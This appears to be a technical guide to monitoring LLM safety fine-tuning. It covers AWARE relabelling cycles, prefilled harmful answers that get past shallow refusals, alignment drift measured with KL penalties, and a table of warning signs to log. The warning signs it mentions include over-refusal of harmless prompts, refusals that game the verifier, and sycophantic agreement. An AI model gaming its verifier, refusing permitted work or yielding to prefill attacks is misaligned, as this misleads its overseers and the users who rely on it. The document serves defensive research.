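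Relabelling has a related weakness even when the harm is obvious. As Bhatt and colleagues describe it, AWARE decides whether to relabel a prompt based on the model's current samples. If the first epoch teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt, its samples in the second epoch score well, so AWARE no longer relabels the prompt and SFT trains on the original harmful answer again. Prompts that AWARE relabels in one epoch, leaves alone in the next and relabels again later would be a sign of this cycle. Keeping the replacement answer for the rest of training would prevent it.

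### Refusals that give way after a few tokens

Safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a response, so a model can refuse reliably and still comply once something makes it begin a harmful answer. The verifier's scores don't show this weakness, because the model always starts its own answers during training.

Bhatt and colleagues tested AWARE by prefilling answers with harmful tokens and plotting the harmful score against the number of tokens supplied. For Constrained SFT and LISA, the score rose steadily as the prefill got longer. AWARE did much better, but how much better depended on the refusals it used for relabelling. With fixed templates such as "I cannot comply", the score started lower than for the other methods but climbed with the length of the prefill. With refusals that the verifier had written for each request, the score was the lowest at every length.

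Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the model has learned refusals that fit the context instead of a fixed phrase. This is plausible because a template concentrates nearly all the refusal training in one opening, which a prefilled answer skips. A refusal that discusses the request also trains later tokens to depend on what the user asked. But the verifier's refusals also vary more in wording than templates do. Training on the same refusals shuffled between prompts would show whether refusals need to match the request or whether variety is enough.

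Both kinds of refusal begin at the first token, so neither teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used do teach this, and a developer who worries about prefilled answers should probably use them alongside refusals. The test is easy to repeat at each checkpoint with openings of, say, 0, 5, 10 and 20 tokens. The warning signs are a curve that gets steeper during training and a growing share of refusals that begin with the same few words.

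### Drift in properties nobody scores

A safety verifier scores only safety, but fine-tuning can change many other properties. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 properties in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training them on mathematics or programming. The properties included refusal, truthfulness, agreement with users' mistaken opinions, social bias, instruction following and stated attitudes to being corrected or shut down.

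Plain SFT changed the measured properties by an average of 4.96 percentage points in absolute terms. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted, 32 stayed within five points of the original, and 10 were unclear. The largest changes were a loss of 26 points and a gain of 18. Gains and losses were about equally common, so a signed average would have shown almost no change.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct solutions changed the measures by only 1.53 points on average. This agrees with the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting, but the reinforcement-learning runs also used a lower learning rate, fewer steps and a small KL penalty, so on-policy training may not be the only cause of the difference. One Llama model also hallucinated more after reinforcement learning, although it refused more of the disguised harmful requests.

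Elcock and colleagues then added a reverse KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. The table covers 112 finer measurements, so its first row differs slightly from the plain SFT average above. "Stable" means the change was statistically shown to be within five points.

| KL weight β | Average change | Shifted | Stable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
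| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest had little effect. The penalty restrained improvements as well as declines. Elcock and colleagues present β as a way to choose between change and preservation, but these figures don't include task accuracy, so they don't show how much the extra stability reduces it.

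Stopping early is less promising here than it is for over-optimisation. In one Qwen model trained on mathematics, instruction following had already dropped 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the end. Some other properties, such as agreement with users' opinions, got worse early and then partly recovered.

Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The tests of attitudes to correction and shutdown compare the probabilities the model gives to two offered answers. A shift in those probabilities may reflect a change in how the model handles two-choice questions, and it doesn't show how the model would behave if someone tried to shut it down.

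The same study suggests that developers could monitor drift through the model's internal activations. For each of seven properties, the researchers measured the distance between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The absolute correlation between changes in this distance and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Some correlations were negative, so a developer would have to calibrate each measure against behaviour before using it. The distance from the original activations also kept growing in cases where behaviour partly recovered, so these measures can indicate when further tests are needed but can't replace them.

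No experiment in this study included AWARE, but its verifier can respond only to what its instructions cover. Adding properties to those instructions would widen the coverage but would also cause more verifier errors and more conflicts with the task. For most developers, a more practical start is a small set of tests on properties that matter for the product, run before training and at a few checkpoints.

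### What to log

Each number needs a baseline, measured before training on a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts that aren't in the training data. In a run as short as AWARE's, checking every 50 updates gives about nine readings. Harmful and harmless prompts need separate curves, because an average score over both can stay flat while the model refuses more of each.

Bhatt and colleagues recommend plotting every prompt by the mean and spread of its scores, coloured by the gate. A low mean with a low spread indicates that all the samples are bad, while a large spread indicates that the model is unsafe only some of the time. The spread adds little information near the top of the scale, though. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.95 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.22, so the spread shrinks partly because the mean rises.

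| What to log | Warning sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of verifier scores | Mean nears its ceiling, but people find the answers worse | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and test the verifier on new answers |
| Share of relabelled examples | Far above the expected share of harmful data, or the same prompts keep returning | False flags, or a return to the original answers | Check a sample by hand and keep replacement answers permanently |
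| Task loss | Rises or swings widely | Alignment weight too large | Lower λ |
| Answer length | Moves steadily in one direction | Verifier favours length, or short refusals are spreading | Compare scores for answers of similar length |
| Refusals on harmless prompts | Rise above the starting model's rate | Over-refusal, or refusals that fool the verifier | Read the refusals and check their scores |
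| Second judge's score | Falls while the verifier's score rises | Over-optimisation | Stop and return to the checkpoint where it peaked |
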